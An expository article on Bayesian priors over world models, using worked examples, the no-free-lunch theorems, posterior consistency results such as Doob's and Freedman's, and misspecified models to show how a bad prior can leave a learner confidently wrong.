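# Priors over world models, and how a bad prior leads a learner to confident error and harmful action

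## Priors, hypotheses and updating

In statistics and machine learning, a prior is the weight a learner (a person, a statistical procedure or an AI system) gives to each possible account of how the world works before seeing any data. Any finite set of observations fits many accounts that disagree about what comes next, so a learner's conclusions depend on its prior as well as its evidence. A good prior can let it find the truth from few observations, while a bad one may cause it to learn slowly, never learn, or become steadily surer of something false. If it acts on a false conclusion, it can cause serious harm.

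The mathematics of updating goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, published in 1763, two years after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the same methods about a decade later, apparently independently. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) tell this history and explain the modern framework in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The framework is built on world models. A world model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each possible observation and, where the learner can act, of each result of its actions. It need not describe any mechanism. For example, "this coin is fair" is a world model because it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, whatever the earlier results. "The coin lands heads somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time" doesn't qualify, since many different world models fit that description.

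The prior spreads probability over world models, and the models to which it gives any weight make up the hypothesis class. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data that in fact arrived. The posterior is the set of probabilities the learner holds once it has taken those data into account. Bayes' rule connects them, and its simplest form compares two models, $H_1$ and $H_2$, in the light of data $D$:

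$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose a machine prints ones and zeros, and a learner considers only two models: the machine prints nothing but ones, or it tosses a fair coin for each symbol. The learner starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 on "nothing but ones". Each printed one has probability 1 under the first model and 1/2 under the second, so it doubles the odds. After ten ones the odds are even, and after twenty they are 1,024 to 1 in favour. A prior probability can be written as a penalty in bits, equal to minus its base-2 logarithm. A probability of 1 in 1,024 is a penalty of 10 bits, and each printed one offsets one bit.

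### Three learners and one sequence

Now suppose the machine prints only ones, and three learners who consider a wider range of possibilities watch it print. The coin-flip learner holds all sequences equally likely. The Laplace learner uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after $k$ ones in $n$ symbols, the probability that the next symbol is a one is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This follows from Bayes' rule if the machine has a fixed but unknown probability of printing a one and the learner starts with a uniform prior over all values from 0 to 1. The reversed learner swaps the counts and uses $(n-k+1)/(n+2)$.

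| | Coin-flip learner | Laplace learner | Reversed learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one at the start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After a single one | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After ten ones | 1/2 | 11/12 | 1/12 |
| After a hundred ones | 1/2 | 101/102 | 1/102 |
| Probability given in advance to ten ones in a row | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 1/39,916,800 |

The reversed learner is like a gambler who thinks a 0 is due. Each additional 1 makes it more confident that the next symbol will be a 0, and it never corrects this error.

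This learner has made no mistake in logic. A learner is coherent if its probabilities obey the axioms of probability and it updates by Bayes' rule, and all three learners meet both conditions. Any rule that, after any history, gives a one some probability between 0 and 1 and gives a zero the remainder can be converted into a prior. The product of its successive predictions along a sequence is the probability of the whole sequence. For 10011, the Laplace learner's product is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. The products for all 32 sequences of five symbols add up to 1, because at every step the probabilities of the two continuations add up to the probability of the sequence so far. The resulting table is a prior in which each sequence is a world model that predicts its own symbols with certainty. Bayes' rule eliminates the sequences that the data contradict and rescales the rest, which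 gives back the predictions of the original rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects* explains this conversion using urns and coloured balls. The conversion works for the reversed rule as well as for Laplace's.

A learner is usually judged incoherent if it would accept, one by one, a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss. The reversed learner would accept no such set, but it would still lose to a bookmaker because it is wrong about the machine.

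Learning in the reversed direction is not always foolish. In *Inductive Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky considers an urn known to hold five red and five white balls. Someone who draws three reds without replacement should then give red a probability of 2/7 on the next draw, whereas Laplace's rule would give 4/5. Even with the printing machine, the reversed learner would have done best on the sequence 10011. It gives that sequence a probability of 1/20, against 1/32 for the coin-flip learner and the 1/60 worked out above for the Laplace learner. The reversed learner fails because its prior fits this particular machine badly, and further updating cannot repair that. Neth points out in *Gruesome predictions* (2026) that a Bayesian's prior determines, before the first observation, how the Bayesian will respond to any evidence.

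### Why every learner needs some bias

The coin-flip learner cannot learn because it favours no sequence over any other, though this makes it look like the most open-minded of the three. After seeing 99 green emeralds out of a hundred, it still gives a probability of 1/2 that the last is green. George Boole noticed this problem in 1854. To learn, a learner must prefer some generalisations to others that fit the same data. Whatever produces this preference is called "inductive bias", whether or not anyone has written it down as a prior.

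One natural repair is to assign equal probability to each frequency instead of each sequence. For two unexamined emeralds, Neth's version gives 1/3 each to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each". After one green emerald, the next is green with probability 2/3, which agrees with Laplace's rule. But the result depends on which words describe the emeralds. Nelson Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain moment, or blue and not examined before then. If that moment falls between examining the first emerald and the second, and the learner assigns equal probability to each frequency of grue, then after one green emerald the next is green with probability 1/3, the same answer the reversed learner gives.

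The case is worse if the moment comes later, say between the tenth emerald and the eleventh. Through ten green emeralds, a learner that applies Laplace's rule to grue makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary Laplace learner. It then assigns probability 11/12 to the eleventh being grue, which now means blue. Unlike the reversed learner, it recovers, but it needs ten more green emeralds to return to even odds.

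Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" could call "green" contrived for the same reason we call "grue" contrived, which is that its definition contains a date. In their language, "green" means grue before that date and bleen after it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman concluded that induction needs a distinction between predicates that one may project onto new cases and predicates that one may not. Neth looks for that distinction in exchangeability, the requirement that the order of the observations should make no difference to their probability. With three or more emeralds, this rules out impartiality about grue, but a grue-speaker can demand exchangeability in terms of grue, which rules out impartiality about green instead. The best reason for preferring "green" is that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when someone looks at it.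 That is sensible, but it is a belief about the world and so part of the bias.

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the point to every possible learning rule. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the mornings before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If the histories are weighted equally, every rule is therefore right half the time on average, including the rule that always bets against the pattern so far.

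David Wolpert, who published the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) he still holds that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average weights all possible worlds equally. That weighting is the same prior the coin-flip learner had, and it amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, so no rule learns under it. Wolpert thinks the user of an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify his uniform weighting, which he does not seem to have done. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption absurd for a world as full of structure as this one. They may be right, but people know about that structure only by induction.

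For any rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. This weaker claim needs no weighting, so it holds regardless of the dispute. For the Laplace learner, one such situation is a sequence in which each symbol is the one the learner gives the lower probability, or a 1 when the probabilities are equal. On the resulting sequence, 101010…, the learner never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, while the rule "alternate" makes no mistakes. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the same construction, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, to show that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.

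### What a mixture guarantees

If no rule is good everywhere, a guarantee has to be relative to something, and for a Bayesian learner the natural choice is its own hypothesis class. The guarantee uses log loss. At each step, the learner's loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10. Since successive probabilities multiply, the total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the whole sequence. On ten ones, the coin-flip learner loses 10 bits, the Laplace learner about 3.5 and the reversed learner about 25.3.

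A Bayesian mixture, $\xi$, gives each sequence $x$ the average of the probabilities that the models $\mu_j$ give it, weighted by their priors $w_j$. For any model $i$ in the class,

$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x)\;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x),$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 \mu_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and the second follows by taking logarithms. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any model in its class by at most that model's prior penalty in bits. For a model with a prior of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. The bound holds on every sequence, even if none of the models is true.

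A mixture that gives each of the three learners above a weight of 1/3 penalizes each by about 1.6 bits. After ten ones, the mixture has lost about 5.0 bits, about 1.6 more than the Laplace learner. The odds of Laplace's rule against the reversed rule have gone from even to 3,628,800 to 1, and the mixture gives another one a probability of about 0.91. So a bad rule does little harm as one hypothesis among several, but it is ruinous when it is the learner's only hypothesis.

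The bound limits the learner's total excess, but not how that excess is spread across observations. A learner can accumulate an excess of 10 bits over ten observations by giving each one half the probability that the better model gave it, or all at once by giving one crucial event about a thousandth of the probability that the better model gave it. The bound also compares the mixture only with the models it contains. If they are all poor, a mixture that does nearly as well as the best of them can still predict badly.

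### Three faults of a prior

If a prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability, no data can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The Laplace learner has a mild form of this problem. It spreads its prior smoothly over every value between 0 and 1 for the probability of a one, so the exact hypothesis "always a one" starts at zero and stays there even after a million ones. Its predictions are still nearly right, because the prior does give weight to the range of values just below 1. Rathmanner and Hutter show that a learner which puts half its prior on the exact hypothesis will give it about 99% after a hundred ones. The errors persist when no hypothesis in the class is close to the truth. The coin-flip learner, in effect, has only the fair coin in its class, so it will predict 1/2 forever. Solomonoff's prior is designed to leave out as little as possible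 by giving some weight to every computable hypothesis.

A prior can also include the truth but give it too little weight. The bound is then finite, and theorems show that under suitable conditions the learner's predictions converge on the right ones, but the learner can make many mistakes before they do. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version of the bound for worlds in which each observation is fully determined by those before it. The total probability that the mixture puts on wrong observations, summed over all time, is at most the natural logarithm of one over the truth's prior. With a penalty of 1,000 bits, this limit is about 693, which allows roughly 693 mistakes if the learner guesses in line with its probabilities. That many mistakes would be tolerable in a program that predicts the next letter of a text, but not in one that sets drug doses.

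The remaining fault is a prior that puts weight on false hypotheses the data cannot distinguish from the truth, which can happen even when the truth also has plenty of weight. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, a watch shows one o'clock, and either the watch is right or it is three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. Both hypotheses give the reading a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds never move from their prior value, however often the owner looks at the watch. Log loss doesn't reveal the problem either, since both hypotheses predict every reading perfectly. Models are observationally equivalent when they give the same probabilities to everything the learner has observed or will observe under its current behaviour, and only the prior determines the odds between such models. Different behaviour could break the equivalence. Looking at another clock would settle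 the question, but an owner who is already sure of the time has no reason to look.

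## When evidence corrects a prior and when it does not

Enough data can make up for a poor prior if the prior has a property statisticians call consistency. A prior is consistent for a given truth if, as observations accumulate, the posterior puts nearly all its probability in any neighbourhood of the true hypothesis, however small. A prior can be consistent for one truth and fail for another, so any guarantee has to specify which truths it covers.

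A hypothesis with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the British statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Nobody can follow the rule exactly for a coin whose bias might be any number between 0 and 1, because at most countably many of those numbers can have positive probability. The usual substitute is to require that every possible bias be in the prior's support, which means that every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. The Laplace learner's uniform prior has every bias in its support, including "always a one", even though each exact value has probability zero.

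Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution over a finite number of outcomes, like tosses of a coin or throws of a die. Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) shows that the posterior then converges to the truth, for almost every data sequence the truth could produce, exactly when the truth is in the prior's support. The exceptions, such as a fair coin landing heads forever, have total probability zero. For priors that put enough weight on every reasonable region, *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) bounds how tightly the posteriors gather around the observed frequencies, and the bounds hold for every sequence of throws of a die, including the exceptional ones.

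### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob published a result that seems to extend this comfort to almost any problem. Under certain conditions, the posterior converges to the true parameter value, except possibly when that value lies in a set with prior probability zero. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, sets out the conditions: the observations are independent draws from a distribution that depends on the unknown parameter, different parameter values give different distributions, and the spaces involved satisfy mild technical requirements. The theorem places no other requirements on the prior.

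The proof uses the learner's successive estimates of any bounded quantity that depends on the parameter. These estimates form a martingale, so the learner never expects its next estimate to be higher or lower than the present one. Bounded martingales converge, and here the limit is the estimate the learner would make from the whole infinite sequence of data. Long-run frequencies in that sequence reveal the distribution, and no two parameter values share a distribution, so the sequence determines the parameter and the limit is the quantity's true value.

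All of this holds with probability 1, but that probability is calculated by drawing the parameter itself from the prior. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, show how weak this guarantee can be. If the prior puts all its weight on a single distribution, Doob's theorem applies, yet consistency fails for every other distribution. The coin-flip learner of the previous section is in this position. It is certain that it will reach the truth because it is already certain what the truth is.

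One of Schwartz's examples is a subtler exception. An unknown number θ is at least 1 and less than 2. If θ is exactly 1, the observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any larger θ, they are spread evenly between 0 and 2/θ. A uniform prior gives zero probability to θ being exactly 1. If θ is in fact 1, the largest observation approaches 1, as it would if θ were just below 2, and the learner's estimate converges to 2. The learner forecasts new observations well, but its estimate of θ is as far from the truth as the range allows. Any positive prior probability on the exact value 1 would fix this.

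Freedman considers Doob's result completely satisfactory if the parameter is drawn at random from a distribution the learner knows. If the parameter is fixed and the learner chose the prior for convenience, the learner needs to know which parameter values are in the exceptional set, and the theorem doesn't identify them.

### When two learners come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 about when learners come to agree with each other. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) states it for two Bayesians who watch the same process and agree on which events have probability zero. Both assign probability 1 to their forecasts of the entire future merging, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero as they observe more. The observations need not be independent.

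The assumption is much stronger than it sounds. A learner that puts half its prior on the exact hypothesis "always a one" gives an endless run of ones a probability of at least 1/2, while the Laplace learner gives it zero, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Diaconis and Freedman note that the theorem usually doesn't cover pairs of Dirichlet priors either, and these are the standard priors over whole distributions. Agreement also doesn't imply truth, since two people with the same prejudice can agree from the start.

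Diaconis and Freedman also prove a version that connects agreement with truth. It uses a weaker sense of merging and assumes that the parameter and the distribution of the data determine each other continuously. Under these conditions, a prior is consistent for every possible true parameter if and only if every Bayesian with a different prior is certain that the two priors' forecasts will merge. This gives even someone who doesn't believe in a "true parameter" a reason to care about consistency.

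### A posterior that settles on the wrong distribution

When observations can take infinitely many values, a prior whose support includes the true distribution may still not lead the posterior to converge to it. In Freedman's best-known counterexample, which Diaconis and Freedman describe, the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, the distribution of the number of attempts up to the first success when each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet for almost every data sequence the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Freedman's theorem shows that, for any true distribution with infinitely many possible outcomes and any false distribution, there is such a prior under which the posterior converges to the false one.

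A simpler prior with the same defect shows how this can happen. It gives probability one half to the false distribution, with parameter 3/4, and divides the rest among truncated copies of the truth. Copy $k$ has the right proportions for the numbers 1 to $k$ and gives every larger number probability zero. The copies come arbitrarily close to the truth as $k$ grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But copy $k$ carries a prior penalty of about $2^k$ bits.

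A draw of $i$ from the true distribution favors it over the false one by $(i-2)\log_2 3$ bits. The average draw is 4, so the evidence against the false distribution averages $2\log_2 3\approx 3.17$ bits per observation. This is strong evidence, but each copy is eliminated as soon as a number larger than its $k$ is drawn.

| Observations | Typical largest number so far | Average loss of the false distribution, in bits | Prior penalty of the first surviving copy, in bits |
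|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 32 | 512 |
| 100 | 17 | 317 | 131,072 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 3,170 | 33,554,432 |

The false distribution fits the data steadily worse, but it remains more probable than the hypotheses that could replace it because their probability falls much faster. If the prior had given the exact truth a probability of one in a billion, a penalty of 30 bits, the truth would typically have become as probable as the false distribution after about ten observations.

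Freedman attributes this failure to prejudice about the tails. A finite sample contains only finitely many of the possible outcomes, so the learner must rely on its prior for the rest. He also found priors that avoid the problem. One construction, which Diaconis and Freedman compare to breaking a stick, gives a random share of the total probability to the number 1, a random share of what remains to the number 2, and so on. If the shares are independent, can fall in any interval between 0 and 1, and have averages that add up to infinity, the prior is consistent for every distribution on the positive integers. A statistician can specify almost any opinions about the first thousand numbers and use stick-breaking for the others.

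### What counts as near the truth

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a hypothesis is the average log-likelihood per observation that it loses compared with the true distribution. This is the relevant distance for Bayes' rule, which updates on likelihoods. For the false distribution above, it is 3.17 bits. Every truncated copy is close to the truth in another sense, but its divergence is infinite because it gives probability zero to numbers that will eventually occur.

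Schwartz proved a version of this point for independent draws from a fixed distribution. The posterior probability of everything outside a given neighbourhood of the truth goes to zero, for almost every data sequence, if two conditions hold. First, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses in the neighbourhood whose divergence from the truth is below $\varepsilon$. Second, some statistical test can distinguish the truth from everything outside the neighbourhood, with error rates that fall to zero uniformly as the sample grows.

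This follows from dividing every likelihood by the likelihood of the truth. Because the test exists, the average relative likelihood of the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ after $n$ observations, for some positive rate $r$. The relative likelihood of hypotheses very close to the truth also shrinks, but only at a rate of about $\varepsilon$, and the first condition lets $\varepsilon$ be smaller than $r$. The hypotheses very close to the truth therefore end up with far more posterior probability than those outside the neighbourhood, however small their prior probability was.

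The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as another of Schwartz's examples shows. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Each rival has a strip of width θ, starting at 0, where its density is almost zero. With a strip 0.01 wide, the density there is about $e^{-99}$. About one observation in a hundred falls in the strip and lowers the rival's log-likelihood by about 99 natural units, so the average loss is about 1 unit per observation. Narrowing the strip doesn't reduce this average, because halving the width makes observations in the strip half as common but roughly doubles the loss from each. Rivals that look almost identical to the truth are therefore no closer to it in divergence. A uniform prior on θ still succeeds, because it gives enough weight to strips so narrow that no observation has yet landed in them. A prior that falls off steeply enough near θ = 0 fails, even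 though it also gives every interval around the truth positive probability.

Even when Schwartz's theorem applies, it guarantees only a weak kind of closeness to the truth. Barron and colleagues point out that the neighbourhoods in her theorem contain many distributions that don't resemble the truth in any practical sense. For a stronger guarantee, they also limit the prior's weight on very rough densities. Without such a limit, some hypotheses with substantial prior weight may happen to peak where the data fell and fit them far too well.

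### Priors that people would use

Freedman designed his 1963 prior to fail, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians usually responded that nobody would ever use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman set out to find failures among priors that people did use or recommend. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, had already shown that a consistent stick-breaking prior can become inconsistent when mixed with extra weight on a single distribution. Harold Jeffreys, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, proposed similar mixtures for testing hypotheses.

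Their 1986 example is a basic measurement problem in which each observation is an unknown quantity plus a random error. The error distribution is also unknown, but symmetric around zero. The prior for the quantity is a normal curve. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet prior centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and adjusted to make the errors symmetric. S. R. Dalal had suggested Dirichlet priors for this purpose in 1979. When all observations differ, a Dirichlet prior treats each error as a fresh draw from its central distribution. In the cases that matter here, the learner therefore estimates the quantity almost as if the errors were Cauchy.

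Diaconis and Freedman explain the failure with a stripped-down case in which the true quantity is 0 and every observation is either $a$ or $-a$, with equal probability. After $n$ observations, a learner who assumes Cauchy errors gives a candidate value $\theta$ a weight of about $e^{-nH(\theta)}$, where

$$H(\theta)=\tfrac12\log\left[1+(a-\theta)^2\right]+\tfrac12\log\left[1+(a+\theta)^2\right].$$

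If $a$ is greater than 1, $H$ is lowest at $\theta=\pm\sqrt{a^2-1}$ and has a local peak at the true value. When $a=2$, the two low points are at about ±1.73. After 100 observations, evenly split, the likelihood of either point is about five billion times that of the truth. If the split is 52 to 48, the likelihood of the point on the side with more observations is nearly 38,000 times that of the other. Chance keeps changing which side has more observations, so the learner is repeatedly almost certain, sometimes of 1.73 and sometimes of −1.73.

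The theorem concerns a smooth error density with its highest peak at zero and a lower peak on each side. For some such densities, when the sample is large, the Bayes estimate is near one wrong value with probability about 1/2 and near its mirror image otherwise. The ordinary average or the median would be close to the true value. The full proofs are in the companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986). If the density instead rises to a single peak and then falls, in a sense that Diaconis and Freedman make precise, the same prior gives the right answer.

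Critics objected that a Dirichlet prior always produces discrete distributions, so a smooth error density was never among its hypotheses. Diaconis and Freedman answer that the smooth density is in the prior's support, since every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. They also note that a Dirichlet prior gives every particular distribution probability zero, so someone can always find, after the fact, a feature that distinguishes a troublesome one. Barron and colleagues' diagnosis seems better. They point out that the prior gives positive probability to weak neighbourhoods of the truth but none to hypotheses at a finite Kullback-Leibler divergence from it. On this account the Dirichlet is a poor choice for errors with a smooth density, and checking Schwartz's condition would have revealed this in advance.

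That reply works less well against a later example. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman review their earlier work on predicting a yes-or-no result from a long list of yes-or-no attributes. Under theory 0, everyone has the same chance of a "yes". Under theory $k$, the chance depends on the first $k$ attributes, so there are $2^k$ separate chances, each with a uniform prior. The sample has $2^n$ people, one for each pattern of the first $n$ attributes. In reality the attributes don't matter, and each result is the toss of a fair coin.

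Theory 0 is true, yet it predicts the data less well than theory $n$. Theory $n$ gives each person a separate unknown chance, and a single toss of a coin with a uniformly distributed bias has the same probabilities as a toss of a fair coin. Theory 0 gives everyone the same unknown chance and spreads its probability over all the possible values, which lowers the probability it gives the data by a factor of roughly $2^{n/2}$. With $n=20$, or about a million people, the data are about 820 times more probable under theory 20 than under theory 0. If the prior weight of theory $k$ is proportional to $1/2^k$, the prior favors theory 0 by about a million to one, and theory 0 remains far more probable after the data. If the weight is proportional to $1/(k+1)^2$, the prior favors theory 0 by only 441 to 1, and the data make theory 20 more probable. The learner then believes that attributes with no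 influence matter a great deal. The first set of weights gives a consistent prior, while the second gives one that is inconsistent, but only when everyone's true chance is exactly 1/2.

It is unclear how much these examples matter for practical problems. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* says they may put too much emphasis on the situations where Bayesian estimation fails. Diaconis and Freedman agree that the data overwhelm the details of the prior in smooth problems with few parameters, but they write that with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". Their theorems concern infinite samples, and it is only their opinion that the same oscillation will appear in large finite ones. The calculation above with 100 observations suggests that the oscillation can appear early.

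### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot uses the gap between inside and outside guarantees to argue against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. "Orgulity" is an old word for pride.

To illustrate the argument, suppose the question is whether the printing machine of the previous section will, from some point on, print only ones. A learner gives half its prior to a fair coin and spreads the other half over all the sequences that eventually become all ones, giving each some weight. A theorem closely related to Doob's implies that the learner is certain its probability for "ones from some point on" will converge to 1 if that is true and to 0 if it is false.

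An adversary who chooses the symbols can keep the learner from ever settling. Whatever the machine has printed so far, a long enough run of ones pushes the learner's probability above 90%, and a long enough irregular stretch then brings it below 10%, so the adversary can alternate the two forever. Sequences on which the learner never settles are typical in a topological sense, because the remaining ones form a set "of the first category", the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. Belot's premises are that a Bayesian must be certain of converging, that failure to converge is typical in this sense for open-minded priors, and that rationality shouldn't require anyone to be certain that a typical outcome won't happen. He concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

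Adam Elga, in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), rejects the premise about certainty. The convergence theorem assumes countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists, and they may rationally doubt that they will converge. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart defend a similar answer in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019). They read Belot as asking only that rationality permit modesty, and they extend Elga's approach to show that finitely additive Bayesians can meet this demand. But Bayesians who give up countable additivity cannot rely on most of the theorems in this section, including Doob's, because those theorems assume it.

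Simon Huttegger gives a different answer in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possibility* (2015). He reads the convergence theorem as a statement about large but finite numbers of observations, because nobody sees an infinite sequence. In the example, the learner can expect to be close to the truth after a million symbols, but it can't be certain that it is.

The premise about typicality also has a weakness. By the same topological standard, a typical sequence of heads and tails has no long-run frequency, because the proportion of heads swings up and down forever. Anyone who based their beliefs on that standard would have to doubt that a fair coin lands heads about half the time. The topological results still show that open-mindedness doesn't guarantee convergence on every sequence. Diaconis and Freedman cite a similar 1965 theorem of Freedman's, which shows that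 when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, most pairs of a prior and a truth are inconsistent, in the topological sense of "most". Neither probability nor topology provides a neutral way to measure how many worlds a learner fails in.

### Disagreement that survives unlimited data

*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, shows that people who see the same endless stream of evidence can still end up with very different beliefs if they are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the question. Standard results on agreement assume that people know how it does.

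Suppose two people want to know whether a chemical is toxic, and a laboratory repeats the same experiment forever. If the chemical is toxic, a fixed proportion of the experiments come out positive, and if it is harmless, some other fixed proportion do. If both people knew these proportions exactly, say 80% and 20%, they would soon agree. But suppose that neither knows them, and that each has a prior density $f$ for the positive rate of a toxic chemical and $g$ for that of a harmless one, both positive everywhere between 0 and 1. After enough experiments they know that the rate is, say, 60%. From then on,

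$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{data})}\;\approx\;\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{f(0.6)}{g(0.6)}.$$

If the likelihood ratio settles at 2 in favour of "toxic" for two people, the one who started at 4 to 1 in favour ends at 8 to 1, and the one who started at 1 to 4 ends at 1 to 2. Their final probabilities are 89% and 33%, and more experiments of the same kind won't change them. If they also disagree about how the experiment works, the ratio can be above 1 for the first person and below 1 for the second, so the same data moves their probabilities further apart.

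This is consistent with the theorems above. Doob's theorem does not apply because it requires different hypotheses to give different distributions, and "toxic with a rate of 60%" and "harmless with a rate of 60%" are observationally equivalent. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem does apply to the two people's forecasts, and both come to expect 60% of future experiments to be positive. They will still disagree about whether the chemical is safe, however many results the laboratory reports.

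## When the true hypothesis is missing

Most of the guarantees in the previous section hold only if the prior's support includes the true hypothesis. Model builders can rarely promise this. A model of an economy or an epidemic leaves things out on purpose, so its builder knows it is false before seeing any data. A hypothesis class is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. The missing hypothesis can concern anything, from the noise in an instrument to what another person wants.

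Bayes' rule does not reveal that the true hypothesis is missing. The posterior probabilities still add up to 1, and they usually become more extreme as the data accumulate. The learner cannot conclude that all its hypotheses are false, because it has divided all its probability among them.

### The least wrong hypothesis wins

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, these are the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, as Shalizi (2009) explains in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. Berk's conditions were restrictive, but Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification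 in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger classes of hypotheses, with one condition on how rich the class is and another on how much prior weight lies near the closest hypotheses.

Two hypotheses are enough to see why this happens. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be their divergences from the truth, in bits per observation. By the law of large numbers,

$$\frac1n\log_2\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\;\longrightarrow\;K_2-K_1 .$$

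How quickly one hypothesis beats another depends only on the difference between their losses. A hypothesis that loses 100 bits per observation beats one that loses 101 as quickly as a true hypothesis, which loses none, beats one that loses 1. A high posterior probability therefore doesn't mean that a hypothesis is close to the truth, however much data the learner has seen.

A learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, and starts with even odds. Compared with predicting from the true probability, the first hypothesis loses an average of about 0.029 bits per toss and the second about 0.126. Over 1,000 tosses the difference adds up to about 96 bits, which gives odds of about $10^{29}$ to 1 for 0.4. Luck typically changes the exponent by about nine in either direction, so the learner still ends up almost certain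 of 0.4, which is false.

This learner is now almost certain that the coin favours tails. It would pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, although the ticket is worth 50p, and it would lose about £100 on a thousand tickets at that price. Yet if the bias really were 0.4, the chance of 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses would be about one in ten billion. The learner still favours 0.4 because 500 heads would be far less likely still if the bias were 0.7. To notice the problem, it would have to check whether either hypothesis could plausibly have produced the data, and Bayes' rule does not include that check.

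### Two hypotheses that are equally wrong

If the learner allows 0.4 and 0.6 instead, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth and Berk's set contains both. The posterior does not stay near one half, because each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds is therefore 0.405 times the excess of heads over tails, and it follows a random walk with a standard deviation of $0.405\sqrt n$ after $n$ tosses.

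Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out how often this leaves the learner in reasonable doubt. The last column of the table gives the share of datasets after which both hypotheses still have a probability between 1% and 99%.

| Tosses | One standard deviation of the log odds | The same as odds | Learner still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 370,000 to 1 | 27.2% |
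| 10,000 | 40.5 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 5 × 10^55 to 1 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 10^176 to 1 | 0.9% |

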